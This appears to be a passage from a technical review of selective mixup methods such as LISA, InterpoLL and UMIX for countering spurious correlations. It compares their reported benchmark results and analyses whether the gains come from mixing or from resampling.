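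We can also add back the core feature c, which matches the label in 90% of examples. Least squares on the original data gave the prediction 0.32c + 0.67a, which always followed the attribute. With intra-label pairs and λ drawn as in LISA, the prediction becomes 0.93c, and with intra-domain pairs it becomes 0.47c. Both give the attribute no weight. Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%. Average accuracy on data like the training set falls from 95% to 90%, because the model no longer uses the attribute, which helps predict the label on such data.

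The exact result for the intra-label rule depends on the attribute having two values. Suppose there are three backgrounds, with shares of 90%, 5% and 5% in one class and 5%, 5% and 90% in the other. If the program draws each partner at random from the same class and a different background, the first background makes up about 50% of the blended material in the first class and 25% in the second. The gap between the classes in that background's share falls from 85 points to 25, but the background still predicts the label.

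The rule also changes how often each image appears. Waterbirds has 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 on land, so if each waterbird on water is paired once with one on land, each waterbird on land is used about 19 times. In the subpopulation experiments, Yao and colleagues also drew a batch from every group at each step. LISA therefore both resamples and mixes the data, and some of its benefit may come from the resampling.

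### Results on the four datasets with a shortcut

Yao and colleagues compared LISA with upweighting and GroupDRO. Sagawa and colleagues proposed GroupDRO in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. It keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so training concentrates on the groups that are doing worst. The table shows worst-group accuracy over three runs.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | GroupDRO | LISA |
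|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 ± 1.9% | 88.0 ± 1.3% | 90.6 ± 1.1% | 89.2 ± 0.6% |
| CelebA | 47.8 ± 3.7% | 83.3 ± 2.8% | 87.2 ± 1.6% | 89.3 ± 1.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 66.0 ± 0.7% | 68.6 ± 0.8% | 73.3 ± 0.2% |
| CivilComments | 56.0 ± 3.6% | 69.2 ± 0.9% | 70.0 ± 2.0% | 72.6 ± 0.1% |

All three remedies do far better than ERM. LISA has the highest score on three datasets, and on Colored MNIST it comes close to the ceiling of about 75% set by the flipped labels. It beats GroupDRO by only two or three points on CelebA and CivilComments, and GroupDRO leads on Waterbirds. Average accuracy is 2.5 to 5.2 points lower than ERM's on every dataset except Colored MNIST, as expected when models stop using a clue that works for most examples.

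The CelebA row needs a check, because the paper describes the task in two ways. Its table of datasets gives hair colour as the domain and "man v.s. women" as the classes. The appendix describes the usual task, in which the label is blond or not blond and gender is the spurious attribute, and it reports group counts for that task. The appendix description is almost certainly the right one, so intra-label mixing pairs blond men with blond women. (The appendix has a slip of its own: it lists dark-haired women as a minority group, though they are the largest of the four.)

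*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces figures from a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues in which LISA and GroupDRO each lead on the dataset where they trailed in the LISA paper. LISA reaches 88.7 ± 0.6% on Waterbirds, against 78.6 ± 1.0% for GroupDRO, and 86.3 ± 1.2% on CelebA, against 89.0 ± 0.7% for GroupDRO. LISA's scores differ from those in the LISA paper by at most three points, while GroupDRO's Waterbirds score is twelve points lower. These differences probably reflect training settings as much as the methods, so a two-point gap in either comparison is weak evidence for choosing between them.

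In the same benchmark, a baseline that resamples the data without mixing scored 77.7% on Waterbirds, well below LISA, and 87.4% on CelebA, slightly above LISA. Park and colleagues propose a method that penalises differences between domains in each class's average hidden representation. They report 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, so LISA no longer has the best published scores.

### Does the choice of pairs matter?

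LISA might have done well only because it trains on many blended images. To test this, Yao and colleagues replaced its pairing rules but kept the same kind of mixing. One replacement, in-group mixup, pairs examples with the same label and domain. In the two-valued example, such a blend has the same attribute and label as the two originals, so the covariance stays at 0.9. They also combined in-group mixup and ordinary mixup with upweighting.

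| Dataset | In-group mixup | In-group mixup and upweighting | Ordinary mixup and upweighting | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.0% | 87.1% | 85.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 58.3% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 24.0% | 71.6% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 69.2% | 69.3% | 66.1% | 72.6% |

In-group mixup alone did better than ERM on every dataset but fell at least 20 points short of LISA on the image datasets. We would expect this gap if LISA's advantage comes from breaking the correlation. LISA's advantage over upweighting is much smaller. The best version of upweighting on each dataset, with or without mixup, trailed LISA by 1.5 points on Colored MNIST, 1.2 on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 3.3 on CivilComments.

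On the balanced training sets described earlier, which had no correlation left to cancel, LISA scored 73.2% on Colored MNIST, 87.1% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA. All three scores were within about a point of ERM and below ordinary mixup. The pairing rules therefore help when the training data contains a shortcut, but otherwise make little difference or do slight harm.

### Reading the domain from the model's outputs

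A model could improve on the worst group and still partly use the background. Yao and colleagues checked LISA with the two measures described earlier, the domain classifier and the divergence between domains. Lower values of either measure indicate less dependence on the domain.

| Dataset | Domain guessed correctly, ERM | Domain guessed correctly, LISA | Divergence, ERM | Divergence, LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
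| Colored MNIST | 82.9% | 58.4% | 6.29 | 0.57 |
| Waterbirds | 95.0% | 90.3% | 1.89 | 0.13 |
| Camelyon17 | 49.4% | 45.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 |
| MetaShift | 68.0% | 66.0% | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Colour was much harder to recover from LISA's scores on Colored MNIST. On Waterbirds, a classifier could still identify the background from the scores nine times out of ten, but on data with the training proportions it could reach 95% accuracy even if the model looked only at the birds. The divergence, which is not affected by those proportions, fell by more than 90%.

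Yao and colleagues also measured the divergence of the hidden representations just before the layer that produces the scores. On Waterbirds it fell from 3.59 to 1.91, a much smaller relative drop than in the scores. The network seems to retain much information about the background while its final layer makes little use of it.

### Results under domain shift

For the five domain-shift datasets, Yao and colleagues used only intra-label pairs. On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, they also let both examples come from the same domain because this worked best. They suggest that domains in those datasets predict the label so weakly that a wider choice of partners helps more than requiring different domains. The column for other methods shows the best of seven designed for distribution shift.

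| Dataset | ERM | In-group mixup | Best of seven other methods | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average | 70.3 ± 6.4% | 75.5 ± 6.7% | 74.7 ± 7.1% | 77.1 ± 6.5% |
| FMoW, worst domain | 32.3 ± 1.3% | 32.2 ± 1.2% | 34.6 ± 0.2% | 35.5 ± 0.7% |
| RxRx1, average | 29.9 ± 0.4% | 24.4 ± 0.2% | 30.8 ± 0.4% | 31.9 ± 0.8% |
| Amazon, 10th percentile | 53.8 ± 0.8% | 53.8 ± 0.6% | 53.8 ± 0.7% | 54.7 ± 0.0% |
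| MetaShift, worst group | 52.1 ± 0.4% | 52.7 ± 0.5% | 52.3 ± 1.0% | 54.2 ± 0.7% |

LISA has the highest mean in every row, and few of its competitors were as consistent. Fish, for example, which aligns the training gradients from different domains, came second on Camelyon17 and FMoW but scored only 10.1% on RxRx1.

The individual gains are less certain. The largest is 6.8 points over ERM on Camelyon17, which is unlikely to be chance alone given ten runs per method. But in-group mixup, which never combines two hospitals, comes within 1.6 points of LISA, well inside the variation between runs. On the validation hospital, LISA was worse than ERM, at 81.8% against 84.9%, so a team choosing between the two by validation accuracy would have picked ERM. According to Yao and colleagues, the validation hospital's scans look much more like the training scans than the test hospital's do, which might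 explain the reversal.

On RxRx1, LISA gained 2.0 points on new experimental batches and 5.3 points on test images from the training distribution (from 35.9% to 41.2%). It seems to have improved the model at the task in general, with part of that improvement carrying over to new batches. The Amazon gain, from 53.3% to 54.7% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, may reflect only one more correct answer. The validation set has 75 reviews per reviewer, and if the test set does too, those percentages correspond to 40 and 41 correct answers.

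MetaShift provides a more direct test, because Yao and colleagues could vary the size of the shift. The test images show cats and dogs on shelves. In the training set, the cats were always on sofas and beds, while the dogs appeared in one of four pairs of settings that were progressively less like a shelf. In the easiest version, with dogs near cabinets and on beds, LISA's worst-group accuracy was 81.3%, compared with 80.1% for ERM. In the hardest, it was 37.5%, compared with 33.2% for ERM, and both were below the 50% expected from random guessing. LISA's gain over ERM grew from 1.2 to 4.3 points as the shift increased.

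### The theorem for Gaussian groups

Yao and colleagues also prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM and ordinary mixup in a simplified setting. There are two classes, 0 and 1, and one domain attribute with two values, R and G. Inputs in each of the four groups follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(y, d) and covariance matrix Σ. The proof assumes the following:

- The difference between the classes is the same in both domains: μ(1, R) − μ(0, R) = μ(1, G) − μ(0, G) = Δ.
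- All groups share the covariance Σ.
- Each class and each domain makes up half of the training data, and the two rare groups, (0, R) and (1, G), each have a share r below ¼.
- The model is linear, and least squares determines its weights.

The best slope for telling the classes apart within either domain is Σ⁻¹Δ. But the model doesn't see Δ directly in the pooled training data. Write δ = μ(0, R) − μ(0, G) for the offset between domains. The difference between the two class averages is then

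Δ̃ = Δ + (1 − 4r)δ,

which includes most of the domain offset when r is small. Under ERM, the covariance between input and label is Δ̃/4. Under intra-label mixing it is Δ/4, and under intra-domain mixing it is Var(λ)Δ. The offset has disappeared from both, for the same reason as in the two-valued example.

The theorem states that, for any p_sel,

E_LISA < min(E_ERM, E_mixup) + O_P(p log n / n + p / (rn)),

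where E is the worst-group error, p the number of features and n the number of training examples. The last term bounds the random error from a finite sample. Let ‖v‖ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which measures a difference in standard deviations, and let ξ = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ̃ / (‖Δ‖ ‖Δ̃‖), the cosine of the angle between the true and the apparent class difference. The theorem then needs two more conditions:

ξ < min(‖Δ̃‖/‖Δ‖, ‖Δ‖/‖Δ̃‖) − Cr, for a large enough constant C

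E[λ²] / max(Var(λ), ¼) ≥ ‖Δ̃‖² + ‖Δ̃‖ ‖Δ‖.

These conditions are restrictive. The first implies that ΔᵀΣ⁻¹δ is negative, so the domain offset must point partly against the class difference. This rules out the simplest case, where bird and background occupy separate, uncorrelated coordinates and the product is zero. LISA does best in that case, since its slope is then exactly proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. The conditions are therefore sufficient for an advantage but not necessary.

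In the second condition, the left side is 1.2 for the λ that LISA uses, so the class averages can be at most about 1.1 standard deviations apart and the classes must overlap heavily. ERM averages 97% accuracy on Waterbirds, and two Gaussian classes that a linear rule separates with that accuracy would be about 3.8 standard deviations apart. The finite-sample term is small only if the rare groups contain many more examples than there are features, and the smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 images. The theorem explains how the mechanism works, but it gives no guarantee for image networks.

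A second theorem extends the result to a new domain with the same Δ and Σ, given further conditions on where the new domain lies relative to the old ones.

### Mixing across inferred groups in language tasks

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) tested a relative of the intra-label rule on text. In one of their tasks, MNLI, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sentence pairs that share many words are usually labelled "entailment" in the training data, so a model can do well by counting shared words.

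Their method, InterpoLL, does not use domain labels. It first trains a small, weak model, on the assumption that such a model will rely on the shortcut. Examples that the weak model gets wrong form the minority, and the rest form the majority. When the main model, BERT, trains on a majority example, the method mixes in the representation of a random minority example of the same class:

z = (1 − λ)f(majority) + λf(minority),

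with λ uniform between 0 and 0.5. The majority example always keeps at least half the weight. Minority examples stay as they are.

Because λ is not symmetric about one half, InterpoLL weakens the correlation without cancelling it. Suppose the weak model in the two-valued example predicts from the attribute alone, so the minority is the 5% of examples where attribute and label disagree. A majority blend then has the attribute (1 − 2λ)y, which averages 0.5y, and the attribute's covariance with the label falls from 0.9 to 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.425. With the core feature included, the least-squares prediction is about 0.71c + 0.50a. The attribute still has substantial weight, but the prediction now takes the sign of c, so worst-group accuracy rises to 90%, as it does with LISA.

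The table compares InterpoLL with ERM and GroupDRO, with results averaged over five runs. The figures for the first three datasets are accuracies on test sets where the shortcut fails. FEVER covers checking claims against evidence, QQP recognising duplicate questions, and FDCL18 detecting abusive posts.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 62.4 ± 1.3% | 72.5 ± 0.6% | 75.6 ± 0.7% |
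| FEVER | 55.9 ± 1.6% | 64.1 ± 0.5% | 68.7 ± 0.8% |
| QQP | 33.8 ± 0.6% | 52.9 ± 0.8% | 56.9 ± 1.0% |
| FDCL18, minority | 35.6 ± 2.5% | 57.3 ± 3.4% | 61.2 ± 0.7% |
| CivilComments, minority | 63.5 ± 0.9% | 69.5 ± 0.9% | 73.9 ± 0.3% |
| Amazon, 10th percentile | 53.8 ± 0.8% | 53.3 ± 0.0% | 55.2 ± 0.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI, FEVER and QQP data fell by less than one percentage point compared with ERM. Larger models of several designs also improved. T5-3B, which has three billion parameters, went from an average of 70.8% to 77.3% over five test sets.

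These results, from a different team working in a different medium, support the idea behind intra-label mixing. We can't infer from them how InterpoLL would compare with LISA, because Korakakis and colleagues include neither LISA nor ordinary mixup in their main comparison. Comparing InterpoLL's 73.9% on CivilComments with LISA's 72.6% would be misleading, since the two teams used different language models and their ERM baselines differ by more than seven points.

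### When the source of the data predicts the label

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares LISA with ordinary mixup on a problem common in medicine. Suppose clinical notes come from two hospitals, and most of the notes from one of them mention drug abuse. A model can learn to predict drug abuse from that hospital's abbreviations. If the hospital later sends a more typical selection of notes, the model will predict drug abuse too often.

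The toolkit creates such a shift by sampling. In training, the label was positive in about 20% of texts from one source and 80% from the other, and at test time these proportions were reversed. The two labels were equally common overall, as were the two sources, so only the link between them changed. Tan and colleagues trained BERT on six datasets, tried 16 random settings for each method and repeated the best one with five random seeds. The confounding variable was the source of the text in three datasets and an attribute in the other three (the patient's sex, whether a text was fiction, or whether a comment mentioned Black people). Upsampling balances the data by repeating rare examples, and downsampling does so by discarding common ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy after the reversal.

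| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | LISA | Upsampling | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse, by institution | 83% | 84% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Hospital death, by admission route | 37% | 37% | 42% | 47% | 47% |
| Hate speech, by source | 51% | 52% | 56% | 58% | 61% |
| Hospital death, by sex | 28% | 29% | 47% | 46% | 51% |
| MultiNLI, by genre | 36% | 36% | 64% | 56% | 63% |
| CivilComments, by mention of Black people | 51% | 53% | 67% | 67% | 72% |

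Ordinary mixup stayed within two points of ERM on every dataset, as the covariance calculation predicts. LISA improved on ERM on every dataset, by four or five points on the source datasets and by 16 to 28 on the attribute datasets. It was also almost as fast, taking 0.59 seconds per training step against 0.58 for ERM.

GroupDRO, in contrast, averaged the same as ERM on both sets of three, probably because the toolkit's formula takes the maximum loss over sources, not over combinations of source and label. A model that relies on the source can have the same average loss on both sources and still fail on the rare label in each, which leaves GroupDRO little to correct. These scores should not count against the version of GroupDRO that did well on Waterbirds.

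The tuned settings for LISA give little support to the advice about p_sel. All six datasets had two domains and the same strength of correlation, yet the selected share of intra-domain mixing ranged from 0 to 1. Each dataset had only 16 random trials, so this range could mean that the best share depends on something else or that the share hardly matters.

Tan and colleagues tested only one two-valued confounder and one direction of shift. In those tests, downsampling was both the simplest and the strongest competitor to LISA. It discards data and does no mixing, yet it matched LISA on one dataset, beat it by four or five points on four others, and trailed it by one point on MultiNLI.

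## Does the benefit come from mixing or from resampling?

LISA's pairing rules determine which images are blended, but they also change how often each class and domain appears in training. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024) argue in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* that this change in sampling explains part of the benefit of selective mixup, and all of it on some datasets. Balancing classes or groups is an old remedy for skewed data that doesn't require mixing.

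Yao and colleagues did not train a model on selected pairs without mixing them, so their experiments could not separate the effect of sampling from the effect of mixing.

### How pairing changes the training data

Suppose a share p of the training examples belongs to class 1 and the rest to class 0. The program draws the first example of each pair at random, so it comes from class 1 with probability p. If the partner must come from the other class, it comes from class 1 with probability 1 − p. Over both members of the pair, the share of class 1 is

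[p + (1 − p)] / 2 = ½.

This holds for any p, with or without mixing. On Waterbirds, pairing each image with one from the other class raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 50%.

We can work out the share of each group in the same way. The table applies four sampling schemes to the Waterbirds counts.

| How the program draws examples | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
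|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (ERM) | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% |
| Different class, any background | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| Same class, different background (intra-label) | 38.4% | 38.4% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Same background, different class (intra-domain) | 37.1% | 12.9% | 37.1% | 12.9% |

The shares that Teney and colleagues recorded in their own runs are within two percentage points of these. Pairing by class alone balances the classes but leaves 95% of each class on its usual background. With the intra-label rule, each class appears equally often on land and water, so the background no longer predicts the label, though landbirds still make up 77% of the images. The intra-domain rule both removes the correlation and balances the classes.

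Pairing examples at random within a class, regardless of domain, does not change how often each domain appears in that class. A landbird's partner is a random landbird, which is as likely to be on land as any other. Any benefit must therefore come from the mixing itself rather than from resampling.

### The theorem for more than two classes

Teney and colleagues extend the two-class result to C classes. Let pᵢ be the share of class i in the training set, and suppose the partner is equally likely to come from each of the other C − 1 classes. Class i then makes up

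p̃ᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) / (C − 1)

of the partners. Averaging pᵢ and p̃ᵢ gives the share of class i among all the examples in the pairs, which differs from the uniform share 1/C by

[(C − 2) / (2(C − 1))] × (pᵢ − 1/C).

The factor in square brackets is 0 for two classes, ¼ for three and just under ½ for 172. The new class distribution therefore lies between the original one and the uniform one. Entropy is concave and highest for the uniform distribution, so moving towards uniform cannot lower it:

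H(p) ≤ H((p + p̃)/2).

This is their Theorem 3.1. The two sides are equal only if the classes were already balanced. The same averaging applies to domains when the rule requires different domains.

The theorem's assumption about partners matters when there are many classes. If the program instead picks partners at random from all examples outside the class, large classes supply more of them. This makes little difference with three classes at 90%, 5% and 5%, where the largest class falls to 47.5% under the theorem's assumption and to 49.7% with random partners. With 172 classes, almost any example would qualify as a partner, so the partners would have nearly the same class distribution as the original data and the rule would do little to balance the classes.

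### The two-valued example without mixing

In the two-valued example, an intra-label pair consists of (a, y) and (−a, y). The covariance between attribute and label is 0.9 among the first examples and −0.9 among their partners. If we put both in the training set without mixing them, the covariance is

(0.9 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.

Each of the four combinations now makes up 25% of the data, because a combination that makes up 47.5% of the first examples makes up 2.5% of the partners, and vice versa. The intra-domain rule gives the same result.

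With the core feature c included, least squares on these unmixed pairs gives the prediction 0.8c. LISA gave 0.93c with intra-label pairs and 0.47c with intra-domain pairs. All three predictions have the same sign as c, so the three models classify every example identically and reach 90% accuracy in every group, which means the benefit in this example comes entirely from sampling.

Requiring only that mixup partners come from different classes would not help here. The classes are already balanced, and each partner has the usual attribute of its own class, so the covariance of the unmixed data stays at 0.9.

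As before, the example can't show whether mixing would help a neural network learn better features.

### Selective sampling on five datasets

To measure the effect of sampling alone, Teney and colleagues trained models on the selected pairs without mixing them, which they call selective sampling. They chose pairs exactly as in selective mixup, put both examples in the batch, and then dropped half of the batch at random to match the other methods' batch size. Any difference from ERM must then come from which examples the model receives.

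The experiments used five datasets on which selective mixup had already shown a benefit. Three come from Wild-Time, a collection of datasets that change over time. On each dataset, the experiments covered every combination of same or different class and domain for the paired examples, with and without mixing.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Linear classifier on fixed ResNet-50 features | Worst-group accuracy |
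| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Linear classifier on fixed features from BERT-tiny | Worst-group accuracy |
| Yearbook | Male or female, from a school portrait | Small convolutional network trained from scratch | Accuracy in the worst period |
| arXiv | One of 172 subject categories, from the title of a preprint | Architecture from earlier work, trained on 10% of the data | Accuracy in the worst period |
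| MIMIC-Readmission | Return to hospital within 15 days, from diagnosis and treatment codes | Sum of learned code embeddings and a linear classifier | AUROC in the worst period |

The main results are averages over nine random seeds. Teney and colleagues reran every baseline in their own code because published results varied considerably, even for supposedly the same method on the same data. They also found unexplained constants in the LISA code and duplicated data in another team's version of CivilComments. For these reasons, they do not directly compare their results with the best published scores.

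On **Waterbirds**, ordinary mixup did worse than ERM, as it had for Yao and colleagues. Sampling the four groups equally brought a very large improvement. The best selective rule was the intra-domain one, and it did about as well as equal sampling but no better. The rules also ranked similarly with and without mixing. Teney and colleagues conclude that resampling explains the whole gain on this dataset. (They describe the correlation between bird and background as reversed in the test data. In the standard test set it is absent, but worst-group accuracy penalises the shortcut either way.)

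The intra-domain rule also did best among the mixing rules on **CivilComments**, and it did even better without mixing the pairs. None of the many combinations of sampling and mixing beat equal sampling of the groups. The paper's conclusion lists CivilComments among the cases where mixing is useful, which is hard to reconcile with the result for the best rule.

Mixing did help on Yearbook. Without mixing, only the rules that required different classes improved on ERM, as expected given the dataset's slight class imbalance. With mixing, pairing different classes no longer helped, but pairing within the same class did significantly better than ERM. Same-class pairing does not change the sampling, so the gain must come from mixing. Sampling the classes equally and then mixing within each class gave the best result.

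On the arXiv dataset, the selective rules outperformed ERM without mixing and did better still with it. Ordinary mixup also helped. Sampling all 172 classes equally did very badly, because the class distribution of the test data is closer to that of the training data than to a uniform one. Sampling time periods equally changed the class balance less and did much better. Teney and colleagues also trained a model on data resampled to match the class proportions of the test set, which a real user would not know. Its accuracy was close to the line relating accuracy to class mismatch for the other sampling rules. Mixing raised accuracy by roughly the same amount at every level of mismatch, which suggests that the effects of mixing and resampling are additive.

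On arXiv, selective mixup was more accurate than selective sampling without mixing on data from after the training period, but much less accurate on data from the training period itself.

### The class proportions in MIMIC-Readmission

Before testing on MIMIC-Readmission, Teney and colleagues had to replace the transformer from earlier work with a simpler model. The transformer did worse than always predicting the more common class, but accuracy had hidden this because the data were unbalanced. They measured AUROC instead, which here is the probability that a patient who returns to hospital gets a higher score than one who does not.

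Ordinary mixup improved slightly on ERM. Equal sampling of the classes also helped, and selective sampling with different classes matched it because the two procedures are equivalent when there are only two classes. Adding mixing brought a small further gain. But when equal class sampling was combined with ordinary mixup, mixing the pairs made almost no difference. The evidence that mixing itself helps is therefore weaker here than on arXiv.

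They attribute the gains to a better match between the class proportions in training and test:

| Data | Share of the more common class |
|---|---|
| Training set | 78.2% |
| Test set | 66.5% |
| Different-class pairs | about 50% |
| Equal class sampling, then random partners | 64.3% |

The numbers only partly support this explanation. Different-class pairing overshoots the test share of 66.5%. It lowers the share from 78.2% to 50%, which increases the distance from the test share from 11.7 to 16.5 points. Only the last row is closer to the test data than the original training set is. Half of its examples come from balanced sampling and half from the original data, so its share is about 64%, the average of 50% and 78.2%.

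To match the test set, examples of the rarer class need an importance weight of 33.5/21.8 = 1.5 relative to the original data, but equal class sampling overshoots this with a weight of 50/21.8 = 2.3. AUROC does not depend on how common each class is at test time, so matching the proportions need not improve it. Balanced sampling may have helped by training the model more often on examples of the rarer class.

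### Regression toward the mean

Moving the training data towards balance can help only if the test data are more balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues call this "regression toward the mean", and they found it in the class distributions of all three Wild-Time datasets. On Waterbirds and CivilComments it comes from the use of worst-group accuracy, which treats all groups as equally important however common they are. Since they picked datasets on which selective mixup had worked, we can't tell from these five how often real shifts are towards balance.

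In the two-valued example, the ERM model follows the attribute, so its average accuracy equals the rate at which attribute and label agree in the test data. The model trained on selected pairs follows the core feature and scores 90% whatever that rate is. Selecting pairs therefore raises accuracy from 50% to 90% if agreement falls from 95% to 50%, but lowers it from 99% to 90% if agreement rises to 99%. It improves average accuracy only when agreement is below 90%.

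Teney and colleagues tested this prediction by reversing the Yearbook task, which trains on portraits from 1930 to 1970 and tests on later ones, where the classes are more balanced. They trained on the later portraits and tested on the earlier ones, so the imbalance grew between training and test. As predicted, the methods that had helped on the original task hurt performance on the reversed one.

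This is good evidence that the benefit depends on the direction of the shift, but the swap changed the people, hairstyles and photographs the model learned from as well as the class proportions. If same-class mixing was among the methods that became harmful, resampling can't be the whole reason, because same-class mixing doesn't change the class proportions. A cleaner test would keep the training set fixed and vary only the class proportions in the test set.

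A result from the original Yearbook task, without any swap, also supports the explanation. For each sampling rule, Teney and colleagues measured how far the resampled training data were from each test period, in both class proportions and image content. In most periods, accuracy was higher when the distance was smaller. The relationship was reversed in the first two test periods, where the classes were even less balanced than in the training data.

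### Resampling and invariant predictors

Yao and colleagues instead credit LISA's success to invariant predictors, noting that LISA's scores depend far less on the domain than those of ERM do. But resampling may have produced that invariance. In the two-valued example, training on balanced groups gives the attribute no weight, so the resulting model is as invariant as LISA's. Yao and colleagues reported invariance for ERM, ordinary mixup, LISA and three methods that penalise differences between domains, but not for a resampled or upweighted model, which might have scored just as well.

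Their test on balanced data also doesn't show whether the benefit comes from mixing or resampling. LISA lost its advantage over ERM when the groups were equal in size, which they took as a sign that it works by cancelling correlations. But the advantage would also disappear if it came from resampling, because the pairing rules don't change the proportions of groups that are already equal.

The reported accuracies suggest that resampling has the larger effect under subpopulation shift. Upweighting, which involves no mixing, achieved about 95% of LISA's improvement over ERM on Waterbirds, 90% on Colored MNIST, 86% on CelebA and 80% on CivilComments.

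Under domain shift, however, the evidence favours mixing. On Camelyon17, FMoW and RxRx1, Yao and colleagues paired images of the same class regardless of domain. This pairing leaves the class and domain proportions unchanged, so resampling can't explain LISA's gains over ERM on these datasets. The gains look more like the benefit of same-class mixing on Yearbook.

Differences in set-up also limit what we can conclude about LISA from the ablation. For their main results on Waterbirds and CivilComments, Teney and colleagues trained linear classifiers on fixed features. Mixing can't improve features that training never updates, so these experiments leave out one of the main ways it might help. On Yearbook, where the network learned its features from scratch, mixing did help. Teney and colleagues also retrained whole networks on the first two datasets for some of the methods and found similar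 results, though on CivilComments they used one seed and the same two-layer BERT-tiny. Yao and colleagues used DistilBERT, a larger model, and only intra-label pairs, whereas the best rule in the ablation was the intra-domain one.

In the first version of their paper, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) called resampling the main driver of the improvements. In the 2024 version they call it a cause, and conclude that the effects of mixing and resampling are additive and largely independent. The later wording fits the results better.

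### Later evidence

*Selective Mixup Fine-Tuning for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Objectives* (2024) says that resampling often performs nearly as well as selective mixup, but that mixup also improves the feature extractor. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) makes the same point in nearly the same words. Both rely on earlier experiments with another selective method, and neither runs a new test of selected pairs without mixing.

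Tan and colleagues did not run selective sampling either, but their experiments come closer to separating the effect of mixing from that of resampling. They trained all the layers of a full-sized BERT, which avoids the problem of fixed features. Their labels and sources were each balanced overall, so upsampling and both of LISA's pairing rules give the four groups equal shares. Comparing LISA with upsampling is therefore close to comparing mixed and unmixed training on the same balance of groups, although they tuned each method's settings separately.

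Across the six datasets, LISA beats upsampling by an average of about a third of a point in worst-group accuracy, and its only large lead is on MultiNLI. Mixing may have helped there, but otherwise these results give little reason to prefer it to plain upsampling when the shortcut is labelled and the groups are large enough to balance.

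## Can mixup reduce a shortcut that nobody has labelled?

LISA and upsampling need the spurious attribute to be labelled for every training example. Most datasets lack these labels, and often nobody knows which attribute to look for. Two methods from 2022, UMIX and SelecMix, combine mixup with a guess about which examples contradict the shortcut. UMIX, like InterpoLL, bases the guess on a model's errors, since a model that recognises waterbirds by the water tends to misclassify those on land. SelecMix relies on the related idea that a model learns the shortcut before the core feature.

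### How UMIX sets its weights

Han, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *UMIX*, train one model to find the difficult examples and then a second one to use for predictions:

1. Train a model with ERM. After each epoch (a full pass through the training data), record which training examples it misclassifies.
2. For each example i, compute uᵢ, the share of epochs within a chosen window in which the model got it wrong.
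3. Give the example the importance weight wᵢ = ηuᵢ + 1, where η is a positive number chosen by tuning.
4. Train the second model on random mixup pairs, with the loss

wᵢ λ ℓ(x̃, yᵢ) + wⱼ (1 − λ) ℓ(x̃, yⱼ),

where x̃ is the blended input. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary mixup.

Suppose the first image shows a waterbird on land that the ERM model misclassified in 3 of 5 epochs. With η = 10, its weight is 10 × 0.6 + 1 = 7. The second image, a landbird on land, was never misclassified and has weight 1. At λ = 0.4, the loss for the answer "waterbird" is multiplied by 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and the loss for "landbird" by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The landbird makes up 60% of the picture, but "waterbird" gets 2.8/3.4 = 82% of the total weight. *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for cross-entropy, the weighted loss equals an ordinary mixup loss whose label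 is shifted towards the higher-weight example, multiplied by the pair's total weight (here 3.4).

Other methods select difficult examples by their current loss, but the selected examples keep changing during training. Han and colleagues average over several epochs for a more stable measure. They describe it as a low-compute substitute for training many models and counting how many get an example wrong.

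The settings differ a lot between datasets. The window covers about 50 epochs on Waterbirds, starting at epoch 50, but the first five or so on CelebA, CivilComments and Camelyon17. The tuned η is 80 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA, 5 on Camelyon17 and 3 on CivilComments. An example that the first model always gets wrong therefore counts 81 times as much as an easy one on Waterbirds, but four times as much on CivilComments.

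### The weights in the two-valued example

In the two-valued example, the ERM model follows the attribute, so it always misclassifies the 5% of examples where attribute and label disagree. These examples get the weight w = η + 1, and the other 95% get weight 1. The weighted covariance between attribute and label is then proportional to

0.95 − 0.05w,

which is zero at w = 19, or η = 18. Mixing random pairs does not change this value.

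A wide range of weights works. With the core feature included and no mixing, the predictions of weighted least squares match the core feature for any w between about 2.1 and 171, giving 90% accuracy in every group. Below that range, the predictions still match the attribute. Above it, the upweighted examples dominate and the model predicts the opposite of the attribute.

### Why mix the reweighted examples?

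Han and colleagues add mixing because earlier studies found that reweighting loses its effect in large neural networks. Such a network can fit every training example, including the rare ones, by memorising them. If it gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.999, the loss is 0.001, and a weight of 7 raises this only to 0.007. The weights affect how quickly the network fits each example but barely change the final model. According to the theoretical work that Han and colleagues cite, reweighted training and ERM tend towards almost the same solutions in such networks.

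Mixing produces new blends in every epoch, which are harder to memorise. It also lets the weights change the best prediction, even for a network that can fit anything, but only when the two images have different labels. For the pair above, the loss is lowest when the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.82, whereas without the weights the best probability would be 0.40. If both images show waterbirds, the best prediction is "waterbird" whatever the weights.

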